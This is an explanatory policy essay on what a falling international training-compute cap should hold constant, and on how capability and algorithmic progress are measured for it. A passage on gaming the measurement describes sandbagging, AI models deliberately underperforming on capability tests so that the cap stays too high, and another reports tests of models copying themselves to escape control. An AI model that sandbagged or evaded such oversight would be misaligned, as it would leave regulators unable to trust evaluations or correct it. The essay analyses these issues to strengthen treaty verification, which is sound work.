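# What a Falling Training-Compute Cap Should Hold Constant: Capability, Danger or Risk

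## What is a falling training-compute cap, and why does it need a target?

A training-compute cap limits how much computation anyone may use to train an AI system. Several draft international agreements contain one, usually as the central rule of a treaty against building AI that nobody could control. Training methods keep improving, so a training run of a given size yields a more capable system each year, and the drafters mostly expect to revise the cap, in practice downwards. A cap that is lowered in this way is called a falling cap. How fast it should fall depends on what it is meant to keep constant, and the drafters have written very little about that.

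They also disagree on where to start. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviews eight proposals, four of which would ban outright any training above a stated amount of computation. The limits range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ operations, a thousandfold difference.

### Computation, capability and software progress

Developers train a model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the many numbers that determine its output. This arithmetic is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single elementary calculation, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare it to the distance a car has travelled; a chip's FLOP per second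 would then be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that one NVIDIA A100, a chip common in AI work, performs about $1.9 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP in a week. A thousand of them would need a little over five weeks to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP (own arithmetic).

Which operations to count is disputed. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long main run on a large body of data, and leave out the fine-tuning that follows, which is smaller and which developers repeat many times. The EU's AI Act also counts the later stages. The choice matters for a cap because, by the estimates Heim and Koessler cite, work after pre-training can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training compute would.

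The frontier is the group of most capable models at a given time, including those their makers have not released. It advances partly because developers use more training compute, which Heim and Koessler estimate has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. It also advances through software progress, meaning better algorithms and data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates software progress in two ways, as the fall in training compute needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability from a fixed amount of training compute.

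For a cap, it is convenient to measure software progress by how much it reduces the training compute a given capability needs. The efficiency factor, $a$, is the number by which one year of software progress divides that compute. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company today needs $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP to train a model that can do a certain job, and that $a$ is 3, which is at the low end of published estimates that run up to 60. A rival could train an equally capable model with $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP after one year and $10^{24}$ after two. Effective compute puts these runs on one scale by multiplying training compute by the software gains since a reference date. If the reference date is today, the $10^{24}$ FLOP run two years from now counts as $9 \times 10^{24}$.

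Better chips don't change the number of operations needed to reach a given capability, so a falling cap in FLOP only has to keep up with software progress. But better chips make each operation cheaper and fit more computing power into a smaller building, which makes a hidden training run harder for inspectors to find, as Koopmanschap and Barten warn.

### Why the drafts limit computation

The most direct rule would forbid AI systems with the capabilities that cause concern, but at present, Pistillo and colleagues write, developers and regulators can determine a model's capabilities reliably only after the fact. Even then the tests are shaky, because scores shift with small changes in the wording of a question, test questions turn up in training data, and a developer who wants to stay under a capability limit could train the model to do badly on purpose. Proving that a model lacks an ability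 is also far harder than proving that it has one.

A rule that applies only after training may not work for frontier models, though checking afterwards might be enough for an ordinary product. Barnett (2026), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), explains why in *The Closing Window*. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but a cluster of only a few can run it. Once the model exists, anyone who holds the file can copy it, and no state can show its rivals that it has deleted every copy. Inspectors would then have to look for a file instead of a data centre.

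Developers have to estimate the training compute of a large run before they begin, because it ties up so many chips and so much money. Outsiders can also check the figure without seeing the model's design. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how. Inspectors locate and count the chips, each data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, and the inspectors rerun a sample of the declared work. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. Scher and Thiergart do not think this would be easy. Rerunning the work requires a data centre that both sides trust, and spreading a run over many small sites would make it harder to spot.

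FLOP is a convenient measure, but it matters only for what it indicates. Training compute correlates with a model's error rate in training, the error rate with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk, so they want a compute threshold to serve only as a first filter. Models that cross it would be examined more closely before any decision about what happens next. Scher and Thiergart would ideally have an international body approve each dangerous project based on a safety case, a documented argument that the project is safe. They fall back on a compute threshold because the science of safety cases is immature.

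A ban relies on the compute threshold more heavily than Heim and Koessler recommend. They would use it as a filter, so setting it too low would create some extra paperwork. A ban has no second stage to correct such a mistake, so the agreement depends entirely on the threshold and how it changes.

### Why a fixed cap does not stop progress

In the invented example, a fixed cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP makes the model that needs $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP illegal on the day the agreement starts. Two years later the model is legal, even though the treaty has not changed.

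The cap does remove growth in spending on single runs. With training compute rising fourfold a year and an efficiency factor of 3, the effective compute of the largest runs grows twelvefold a year. A cap that froze those runs at their present size would slow this to threefold (own arithmetic), which is still far from a stop. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) accept in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* that innovation would soon make any fixed threshold out of date.

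The cap might also slow software progress, because researchers have to run experiments to find better algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) is a first attempt to measure how much computing that takes. But a limit on the size of each run would still let a developer do many small ones. This is presumably why Scher and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would restrict research on algorithms as well as cap training compute.

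### The treaty draft of 2023

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains the full draft text of a Treaty on the Prohibition of Dangerous Artificial Intelligence, in fourteen articles. The title page lists only Andrea Miotti as author, but the review *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) attributes the draft to Miotti and Akash Wasil, who together wrote its companion paper, *Taking control* (2023).

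Article II prohibits the parties from developing, deploying, transferring, possessing or using AI systems above a Moratorium Threshold, initially $10^{24}$ FLOP, for civilian or military purposes. Anyone who develops or uses a system between that limit and a lower Danger Threshold, initially $10^{21}$ FLOP, must show that they follow safeguards such as outside audits and information security. A single A100 could reach $10^{21}$ FLOP in about five weeks (own arithmetic), so the regulated band begins very low. The 2025 review gives this lower figure as the draft's threshold, which makes the ban look a thousand times stricter than it is. Miotti's Danger Threshold is an amount of computation, but in the calculations that follow, "danger threshold" in lower case means a level of capability that the parties judge unacceptable to reach, such as the automation of AI research.

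Under Article III, the parties meet in Geneva one year after the treaty enters into force, and at least once a year after that, to review the Moratorium Threshold. The reason given is that dangerous AI systems "will require fewer computing resources over time" because of algorithmic progress and other improvements, such as new prompting techniques. Miotti writes in the summary at the head of the draft that both thresholds will have to be "lowered", a word that Article III does not use. He gives no rate or formula, and no article contains a test for whether a reduction is sufficient.

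The text does not specify what lowering the cap should hold constant, and its articles suggest different answers. Article II describes compute as a proxy for a model's capabilities, which suggests that the cap should fall as the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls. Article III mentions only dangerous systems, and a cap could keep those out of reach while the best permitted AI kept improving. Under Article VI, a future agency would adjust both thresholds and could lift the moratorium on compelling evidence that it can build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence safely, which suggests a concern with risk.

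The ambiguity would matter at the first review. Suppose three delegations agree on every technical fact, including an efficiency factor of 3 (the numbers are again invented), but each can cite the treaty for a different position. The first wants the best legal AI to stay as it was on the day of signing, so it divides the cap by three and proposes $3.3 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The second thinks that danger begins at a capability that took $10^{26}$ FLOP to reach at signing and takes $3.3 \times 10^{25}$ now. That is still 33 times the cap, and a tenfold margin would satisfy this delegation, so it votes to leave the cap unchanged. The third notes that safety methods have improved during the year and asks whether the cap might go up.

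### The general rule

A single formula covers these positions. Write

$$T(t) = F(K^*(t),\, t).$$

Here $t$ is the time in years since the agreement began, and $T(t)$ is the cap, the largest training compute the agreement allows at that time. $K$ is a level of capability, and $F(K,t)$, the required compute, is the FLOP needed at time $t$ to train a model of that level. The permitted level, $K^*(t)$, is the highest capability the parties mean to allow at time $t$. The parties decide how capable the best legal model may be, find out how many FLOP it currently takes to train such a model, and set the cap at that number.

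The formula separates $F$, an uncertain but measurable fact about technology, from $K^*$, a choice that measurement can't settle.

In the simplest case software progress cuts the required compute by the same factor every year:

$$F(K,t) = \frac{F(K,0)}{a^t},$$

where $F(K,0)$ is the compute that level $K$ needed at the start and $a$ is the efficiency factor. This builds in two assumptions that may well be wrong, namely that $a$ stays constant over time and that it is the same for every level of capability. Granting them, the change in the cap from one year to the next is

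$$\frac{T(t+1)}{T(t)} = \frac{1}{a} \times \frac{F(K^*(t+1),\,0)}{F(K^*(t),\,0)}.$$

The first factor is software progress, which always lowers the cap. The second is the change in the permitted level, measured by the compute each level would have needed at the start. If the permitted level stays the same, the second factor is 1 and the cap falls by a factor of $a$ each year. If the parties let the permitted level rise, the cap falls more slowly, and it stays constant when the second factor equals $a$. A fixed cap therefore also has a target, even if nobody chose it, because it lets capability rise exactly as fast as software progress allows.

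The three goals are three choices of $K^*(t)$:

- **Constant capability:** $K^*$ stays at the level of the frontier on the day the agreement begins.
- **Danger margin:** $K^*$ stays at a fixed level some distance below the danger threshold, wherever the frontier happens to be at the start.
- **Constant risk:** $K^*$ moves, up or down, so that the hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet, remains the same.

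Each target has supporters, though they seldom present it as one option among several. Al Ramiah and colleagues would adjust the threshold whenever a model reaches a given performance with less compute than the previous best, which is a rule for holding capability constant. Setting the limit in effective compute, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, amounts to the same rule. Pistillo and colleagues discuss this idea but object that there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute, and that it would not account for protective measures developed in the meantime. Barnett would have governments lower the threshold once catastrophically dangerous models can be trained beneath it, so his target is the danger margin.

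Constant risk is the least familiar of the three targets. Heim and Koessler come near it when they list reasons for moving a threshold that are unrelated to algorithms, including the number and skill of malicious actors and how well society has adapted to attacks and failures. The model in Gan (2026), *Agreements Have a Clock*, shows how constant risk differs from constant capability. When the parties freeze capability, the hazard of having such systems in use continues but shrinks as safety research accumulates. In his illustrative calibration, one year of that research multiplies the hazard by about 0.36. Under these assumptions, risk would fall each year if a cap held capability constant, so a cap that held risk constant would let capability rise.

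## What counts as "the same capability", and can it be measured?

To hold capability constant, the parties to an agreement need a reference point. They could use the best AI model that exists on the start date, or the best model that anyone could train on that date without exceeding the cap. They could also describe an ability, such as carrying out a research project without human help, and forbid the training of any model that has it. These reference points can represent very different levels of capability.

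Suppose the agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted, with its limit of $10^{24}$ FLOP, had started in September 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from dozens of tests. Its score was 167, according to Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). A run within the limit would have produced a much weaker model. Two open models from 2025, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, both score about 140 in Epoch AI's published table, and MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* puts their training compute at about $4 \times 10^{24}$ and $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP respectively. Methods have improved since, so this example assumes that the best model trainable under the cap scores 150 on the start date and 156 a year later (both figures are invented).

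Delegates who meant to hold the world at GPT-6 Astra's level would see no problem at the first review, and at six points a year they could leave the cap alone for almost two more years (own arithmetic). Delegates who meant to hold constant the best model trainable under the cap would find that it had already improved, and would lower the cap at once. The first delegation in the invented treaty review meant this when it divided the cap by three. Delegates who had banned models that can do research unaided would learn little from either number and would have to test for that ability.

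Old models complicate this further, because MIRI's draft allows people to keep using models trained before the agreement, even those far above the limit, and to add up to $10^{23}$ FLOP of further training to them. The most capable legal AI would then be an old model that keeps improving.

The choice of level also depends on what worries the parties. MIRI points out that someone concerned about job losses might want no model ever to surpass the existing ones, because even small improvements could eliminate jobs. MIRI itself aims to prevent superintelligence, and it recommends staying below the present frontier only as a precaution, because nobody knows how far above it the danger begins. Better evidence about the danger could therefore change the limit it recommends.

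### Released models and internal ones

"The best model in existence" is also ambiguous, because developers keep stronger models in-house than they release. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that capabilities on Anthropic's own benchmark index had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR attributed the difference to the unreleased models in the internal data. The blogger thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone would still be consistent with one release being a jump and the pace otherwise staying the same.

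If the parties freeze capability at the level of the best released model, a company may already have a better one on the first day. Using the best internal model instead requires inspectors to test a system that outsiders have never seen, and it gives every developer a reason to finish its largest training run just before the start date.

Using the best model trainable under the cap as the reference avoids both problems, and the parties don't have to name a capability level because the initial cap sets it. But at each review they have to find the smaller training run that now produces an equally good model, so they need a way to measure how good models are.

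### A combined index

The ECI is the most developed candidate. Epoch AI assumes that each model $m$ has a single capability $C_m$, and that its expected score on benchmark $b$, a standard set of test tasks, follows an S-shaped curve:

$$s_{mb} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

$D_b$ is the difficulty of the benchmark, and $\alpha_b$ is how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates these quantities together. Models with scores on both an old and a new benchmark link the two, so Epoch can compare models that have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch requires at least four scores per model and uses the model's best result on each benchmark across settings.

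A single number can roughly measure capability because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks.

The scale is a convention. Epoch AI fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150, and may revisit both choices. Every other score can shift a little whenever Epoch adds data, even if nobody has retested the model. The set of tests changes too, and an earlier overview from Epoch AI counted only 41. A treaty that froze "167" would therefore freeze a number whose meaning can change. Naming a reference model would be safer, provided that somebody keeps a working copy and continues to test it. Commercial developers will not do this unprompted. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* already lists that model as deprecated in favour of GPT-6.2 Astra.

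The index is also coarse. Epoch's 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the highest scorer of June 2026 at 162.5, runs from 159.3 to 165.8. The frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so three points either way is about two and a half months of progress (own arithmetic). The index is precise enough to show a trend, but less reliable for deciding whether a particular small model has caught up with the reference model.

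*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a deeper objection. It compares the ECI to IQ, where modelling assumptions determine the size of each step, so equal steps on the scale need not be equal steps in ability. This matters less for a freeze, because reviewers holding capability constant only have to judge whether a new model is better than the reference model, not by how much. Parties who want a margin below a danger threshold do need to know how far below it a model is, so the objection applies fully to them.

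### How one number can stay flat while an ability rises

Models with the same average score can differ in particular abilities. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* statistically breaks down the scores behind the index and finds that one general component accounts for about half the variance. The next largest component is much smaller and only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at multi-step work with tools but weaker at vision and mathematics. Anthropic's Claude models rank highest, hence the name. The analysis treats this as modest evidence that developers can improve some abilities without improving the rest.

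*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), from the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, takes this further by estimating four abilities for each model: abstract puzzle-solving, scientific knowledge, agentic work and the older kind of question-answering. The best models rank above every group of human experts in scientific knowledge but below them in puzzles, and no single scale can produce both orderings.

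A developer under a frozen index could keep shifting effort towards one field, let the others slip a little, and never exceed the permitted score. Epoch's guide describes a model whose mathematics results fit a score of 160 while its general score is 155, so a limit of 155 would allow it. Hacking is the obvious worry, because Epoch's separate index for cyber ability includes many tests that the general index leaves out.

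Capability is also uneven in ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, its November 2026 update, estimates that the company's agents complete 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, 35% in launching them and 25% in writing code for running finished models. Freezing average capability would let the weakest of these skills catch up, and that skill may be what stops the system from doing the whole job.

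### Task length

METR's time horizon uses a more intuitive unit, time. METR gives the same tasks to models and to skilled people and rates each task by how long people take. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds on 50% of tasks. A delegate with no technical training can understand a freeze at an eight-hour horizon.

But the number depends on the tasks. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although the models had not changed.

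Long time horizons are particularly hard to measure precisely. METR measured Claude Opus 4.5's 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* quotes METR's explanation that the suite had too few long tasks to set a firm upper bound. By May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks METR then had. It also warns that METR may measure some releases late or not at all, which would be unacceptable for an inspectorate.

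METR has since extended the suite, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the added tasks take people far longer, and some of them call for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. The extension therefore deals with the shortage of long tasks, but it also shows that a horizon built from automatically checkable tasks leaves out part of the ability that may matter for a treaty. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI does on real research inside OpenAI and Google. A steady overstatement would not harm a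 freeze, because it would affect the reference model as well. But if developers improve small models mainly on checkable tasks, the cap would fall to offset gains that barely exist in practice.

The scale is uneven as well. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. If the frozen level lay between 2 and 30 minutes, a very small improvement would look like a very large breach.

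### Precision at the frozen level

Everybody can see what a single benchmark contains, but it works only over a narrow range. In the curve behind the ECI, a small gain in capability moves the score most when the model gets about half the answers right, and only about a fifth as much at 95% (own arithmetic). Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the trade-off in designing a replacement. A benchmark with a thousand questions of similar difficulty detects small differences near that difficulty and nothing elsewhere. Spreading the questions from easy to hard covers a wide range, but leaves so few at each level that the result is noisy.

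A freeze needs the narrow kind of test, with its questions concentrated at the permitted level. The field mostly builds tests for the newest models, so a cap set well below the frontier requires precision in a range that most testers no longer target. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the team acknowledges that its coverage of smaller models is spottier. Sparse data can make the index nearly useless for a given model. Epoch's interval for Qwen3-Max, from the Chinese company Alibaba, runs from 140.5 to 157.8, more than a year of frontier progress. The four-ability model has scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-taker and benchmark. The parties could fix much of this by paying for a large test at the right difficulty and running it on every model near the line. They would have to choose the level first, though, and that choice also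 affects how fast software progress appears to be.

### Tests for dangerous abilities

If the permitted level is a described ability, the parties have to test for that ability directly. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gives examples of such tests. The institute separately measures hacking, chemistry and biology, and the skills an AI would need to escape control. On its tests of whether a model can copy itself to other machines, success rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. On hacking tasks at an apprentice's level, success rose from just over 10% in early 2024 to 50%. A general index would not show these changes separately.

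Dangerous-capability tests cover only dangers that somebody has thought of, so Al Ramiah and colleagues reject them as the trigger for a pause. Their rule for adjusting the compute threshold would instead rely on a broad suite of ordinary tests, with a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. They leave open which tests to include. The two methods miss different things, so a treaty body would do better to run both, using the broad suite to track software progress and the dangerous-capability tests to catch an ability that improves while the average score stays flat.

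### The model and its surroundings

All these yardsticks attach a score to a model, but a model never takes a test alone. A harness, the software around it, presents the task, stores notes, carries out the model's actions and returns the results. (Some researchers call it a scaffold.)

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle environments that people can all solve, depended heavily on the harness. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reported two results on the same day in September. The model scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every developer, and 99.9% on a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The foundation treats the lower figure as the one to compare across developers. The 37-point difference is not a gain in the model's capability, because the 99.9% measures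 the model together with OpenAI's software.

This also happens in software engineering. On a standard set of problems, the UK AI Security Institute found that the best outside scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40% in late 2024, though the gap has since narrowed.

A cap on training compute does not limit harnesses. Two years into the agreement, reviewers might find that a small new model in a modern harness matches the reference model in its original one, partly because of the harness. If they ignore the harness's contribution, they will credit the whole match to better training and lower the cap accordingly. If they test the reference model in the modern harness too, they isolate the gain from training and lower the cap less, but the smaller cut does not offset the gains that better harnesses have brought to the best AI in use. The right method depends on whether the parties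 want to freeze the capability of the models themselves or what people can do with them. When checking for dangerous abilities, testers should use the strongest harness they can find, because an attacker would.

### Gaming the measurement

Developers already train with the tests in mind. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* calls the extreme form of this "benchmaxxing", where a developer pursues high scores while the underlying abilities lag. Epoch sees some evidence that makers of open models do it more aggressively.

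A falling cap would mostly give developers an incentive to avoid high scores on capability tests. A high score from a small training run is evidence that the cap should come down, so developers who want to keep a higher cap would prefer a mediocre score. Deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, keeps the cap too high, which is more dangerous than making it fall too fast, as training to the test does. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can sometimes sandbag when prompted to. It had seen no evidence that they do so unprompted, but its report covers models only up to October 2025.

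The most concrete proposals for measuring capability under regulation come from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2040* scenario. Its *How to pace the US frontier* proposes that auditors evaluate both internal and released models on a metric like the ECI, with some private benchmarks and perhaps more weight on risky abilities such as automating AI research. The government would then adjust its limits according to the results. To counter sandbagging, the group suggests training the model further on AI research tasks, to bring out abilities it has been holding back, and having automated auditors review the company's research for any sign that it trained a model to underperform. The group thinks these checks would probably work.

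Extra training, research reviews and private benchmarks all have limits that the proposal doesn't discuss. If a model does much better after the extra training, the auditors still have to decide whether the training uncovered an ability or taught it. A review of the company's research won't find incriminating work that the company kept out of the record. Private benchmarks are harder to train for, but outsiders can't check them, and results from different private sets aren't directly comparable. According to *Epoch AI*, an unofficial page of notes, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI uses mostly in-house tests, so its scores can't be compared directly with the public ones.

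Getting access to the evidence may be the hardest part. Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, yet METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. Reviewers of a cap would need much the same information, because a record of how little compute a given capability now takes, and why, is close to a set of instructions for reproducing it. In an international body, some reviewers would work for rival governments.

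## How much training compute does a given capability need, and how fast is that falling?

Without the developers' own records, a review body would have to use public evidence to estimate both the compute needed to reach the permitted level of capability on the day the agreement starts and the efficiency factor, $a$, by which that compute falls each year. Published estimates of $a$ run from about 1.6 to 60, and newer studies have widened the range.

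### The starting point

If a developer publishes a language model's parameter count $N$ and the number $D$ of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data, outsiders can estimate its pre-training compute as roughly $6ND$ FLOP. A model with $10^{11}$ parameters trained on $10^{13}$ tokens would need about $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP (own illustration). Frontier companies rarely publish either number. The largest outside estimate for a single model is about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, for Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. That is 500 times the cap in MIRI's draft (own arithmetic). No comparable estimate seems to exist for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra.

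The largest run is also a poor measure of the compute a capability requires, because developers can use more than the minimum. In a 2026 Epoch AI post reviewing the evidence, the researcher Anson Ho notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. On those figures, reaching Grok 4's level required no more than about $10^{26}$ FLOP by August 2025 (own arithmetic). Part of Grok 4's computation went into post-training, so the figure also depends on which operations a treaty counts. Delegates who agreed to freeze capability at the level of a named 2025 model could still propose first caps that differ by a factor of five.

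### Following the cheapest models

The simpler way to estimate $a$ is to fix a score and see how little compute has been enough to reach it at each date. The researcher lists the models that reached the score, keeps only those that used less compute than every earlier one, and fits a straight line through the logarithm of their compute against their release dates. If the requirement falls from $F_1$ to $F_2$ over $\Delta t$ years, then

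$$a = \left(\frac{F_1}{F_2}\right)^{1/\Delta t}.$$

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, outscored the company's Qwen2.5-72B about seven and a half months after the older model's release. It used about $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of training compute, roughly a tenth of what the older model had used, which is equivalent to a fortyfold fall per year (own arithmetic). The compute needed to match the older model therefore fell from well above a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP to just below it.

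Aaron Scher made this comparison to check a larger analysis, summarised in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The larger analysis covered models from 2023 to 2025, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and an Artificial Analysis index that then averaged ten benchmarks. He fitted a separate line for the training compute needed to reach each score level. The median fall was 16-fold a year, and the average was close to 60-fold when he weighted the lines by his confidence in the data behind each. After considering other studies, he estimated a 20-fold fall for the coming year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

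In September 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated $3.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP of training. Scher expected that a year later the least compute used to train a model scoring 65 would be about $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, with an 80% interval from $1.9 \times 10^{22}$ to $1.9 \times 10^{24}$. His best guess would put that capability well within a $10^{24}$ FLOP cap after one year, but the top of his interval is above the cap.

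Each line in this method rests on a handful of models, so one wasteful run can distort it. From Grok 4 to GPT-5, the compute needed fell fivefold in one month, which would be $5^{12}$, or about 240 million-fold, over a year. Ho doubts that this reflects real software progress. Similarly, Grok 3 was the first model in Scher's data to score 45, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached that band about a week later with roughly a tenth of the compute, a drop too fast to come from better methods.

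### Fitting a model of compute, time and capability

The alternative is to write down a formula linking compute, date and capability and fit it to all the data at once. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, did this with more than 200 test results for models from 2012 to 2023. They measured performance by the loss, which is lower the better a model predicts the next word of a text, and assumed that

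$$L = E + \frac{A}{(N q_N)^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{(D q_D)^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that no model can get below, and $A$, $B$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. $q_N$ and $q_D$ stand for software quality, so doubling $q_D$ has the same effect as doubling the training data. The team assumed that both grow exponentially over time and estimated how fast they must have grown to explain the results. It found that the compute needed to reach a given loss had halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. That is a fall by a factor of 2.8 a year, usually rounded to 3. The estimate covers only pre-training and stops in 2023, so it is better read as a historical rate than a current one.

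*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* replaces the loss with the combined capability score that became the ECI, on its original scale. For each model $m$ it assumes that

$$C_m = k \log F_m + b,$$

where $F_m$ is the training compute, $k$ is how much capability a given proportional increase in compute buys, and $b$ is software quality. If $b$ rises by $\Delta b$ in a year, then $\log F_m$ can fall by $\Delta b / k$ without any loss of capability, so

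$$a = e^{\Delta b / k}.$$

The estimate of $k$ comes from three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same software to train models of several sizes, so differences in capability come from compute alone. The average $k$ was 0.168. Among the strongest models, $b$ had risen by 0.297 a year, which gives a yearly factor of $e^{0.297/0.168} = e^{1.77}$, or about 6.

The result is very sensitive to $k$, which comes from only twelve models. Using the Llama 2 family's $k$ of 0.20 gives a fourfold fall per year, while using Llama 3.1's $k$ of 0.12 gives a twentyfold fall. A low $k$ means that extra compute adds little capability, so the formula attributes more of the observed progress to software. The team couldn't explain why Llama 3.1's $k$ was so different.

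The same fit gives a central estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stopped growing, with a plausible range of 0.1 to 0.5. The central estimate is a little over half the frontier's actual recent pace of 0.55 units a year (own arithmetic).

| Estimate | Models covered | Method | Yearly fall in required compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 2012–2023, pre-training | Statistical model | 3× | 1.5–64× after a later update of the data |
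| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, main result | Strongest models up to 2025 | Statistical model | 6× | 1–50× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, cross-check | Cheapest models at each score | Lines | 10× | 2–400× |
| Scher, for MIRI | 2023–2025 | Lines | 16× or 60× | 2–200× around a best guess of 20× |
| Ho, for Epoch AI, 2026 | Review of published estimates | Judgement | 10× | 2–50× |

Some of the ranges are confidence intervals from a fit, some show the spread between model families or score levels, and Ho's and Scher's are 80% intervals based on their personal judgement. Ho also warns that his answer might change from day to day.

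### Catching up and moving ahead

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Scher's lines measure catch-up, which is how quickly the training compute needed for a capability falls once somebody has reached it. Progress at the frontier is how much further the best developer could get with the same compute. Catch-up may well be faster, since followers know the goal is reachable and often know roughly how the leader got there.

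They can also learn from the leader's model directly. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to reproduce a larger one's outputs. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Published compute figures normally leave out the teacher's training, so distillation looks like a large gain in software. But as Ho points out, it doesn't let anyone go beyond the teacher. If the world's largest models took $10^{25}$ FLOP to train, distillation would let developers match them with less compute, without enabling another $10^{25}$ FLOP run to surpass them.

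*A Rosetta Stone* therefore leaves distilled models out of its main estimate. Scher thinks this is a mistake because developers will use existing models to train new ones. He seems right about a cap that holds capability at a level somebody has already reached, since the parties want to know what a small run can produce, wherever its training data came from. But if no model has reached the level, as with a danger threshold above today's frontier, there is no model at that level to distil from, and the frontier rate is the better guide.

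The two rates would probably converge under a long agreement. MIRI's draft keeps old models legal, so for the first few years developers would have teacher models much stronger than any they could train. Once the small models had caught up with the best old models, developers could no longer use them to make progress with little compute.

### Better data, post-training and the tests

If Ho's best guess of tenfold a year is right, DeepSeek-V3's software would have to be about a million times more efficient than that of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier, though the two designs are not very different. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), the researcher Beren Millidge explains the gain by developers' switch from raw web pages to heavily filtered and partly synthetic training text. Even so, he saw signs by mid-2025 that real algorithmic advances, such as reinforcement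 learning that works on language models, were contributing more.

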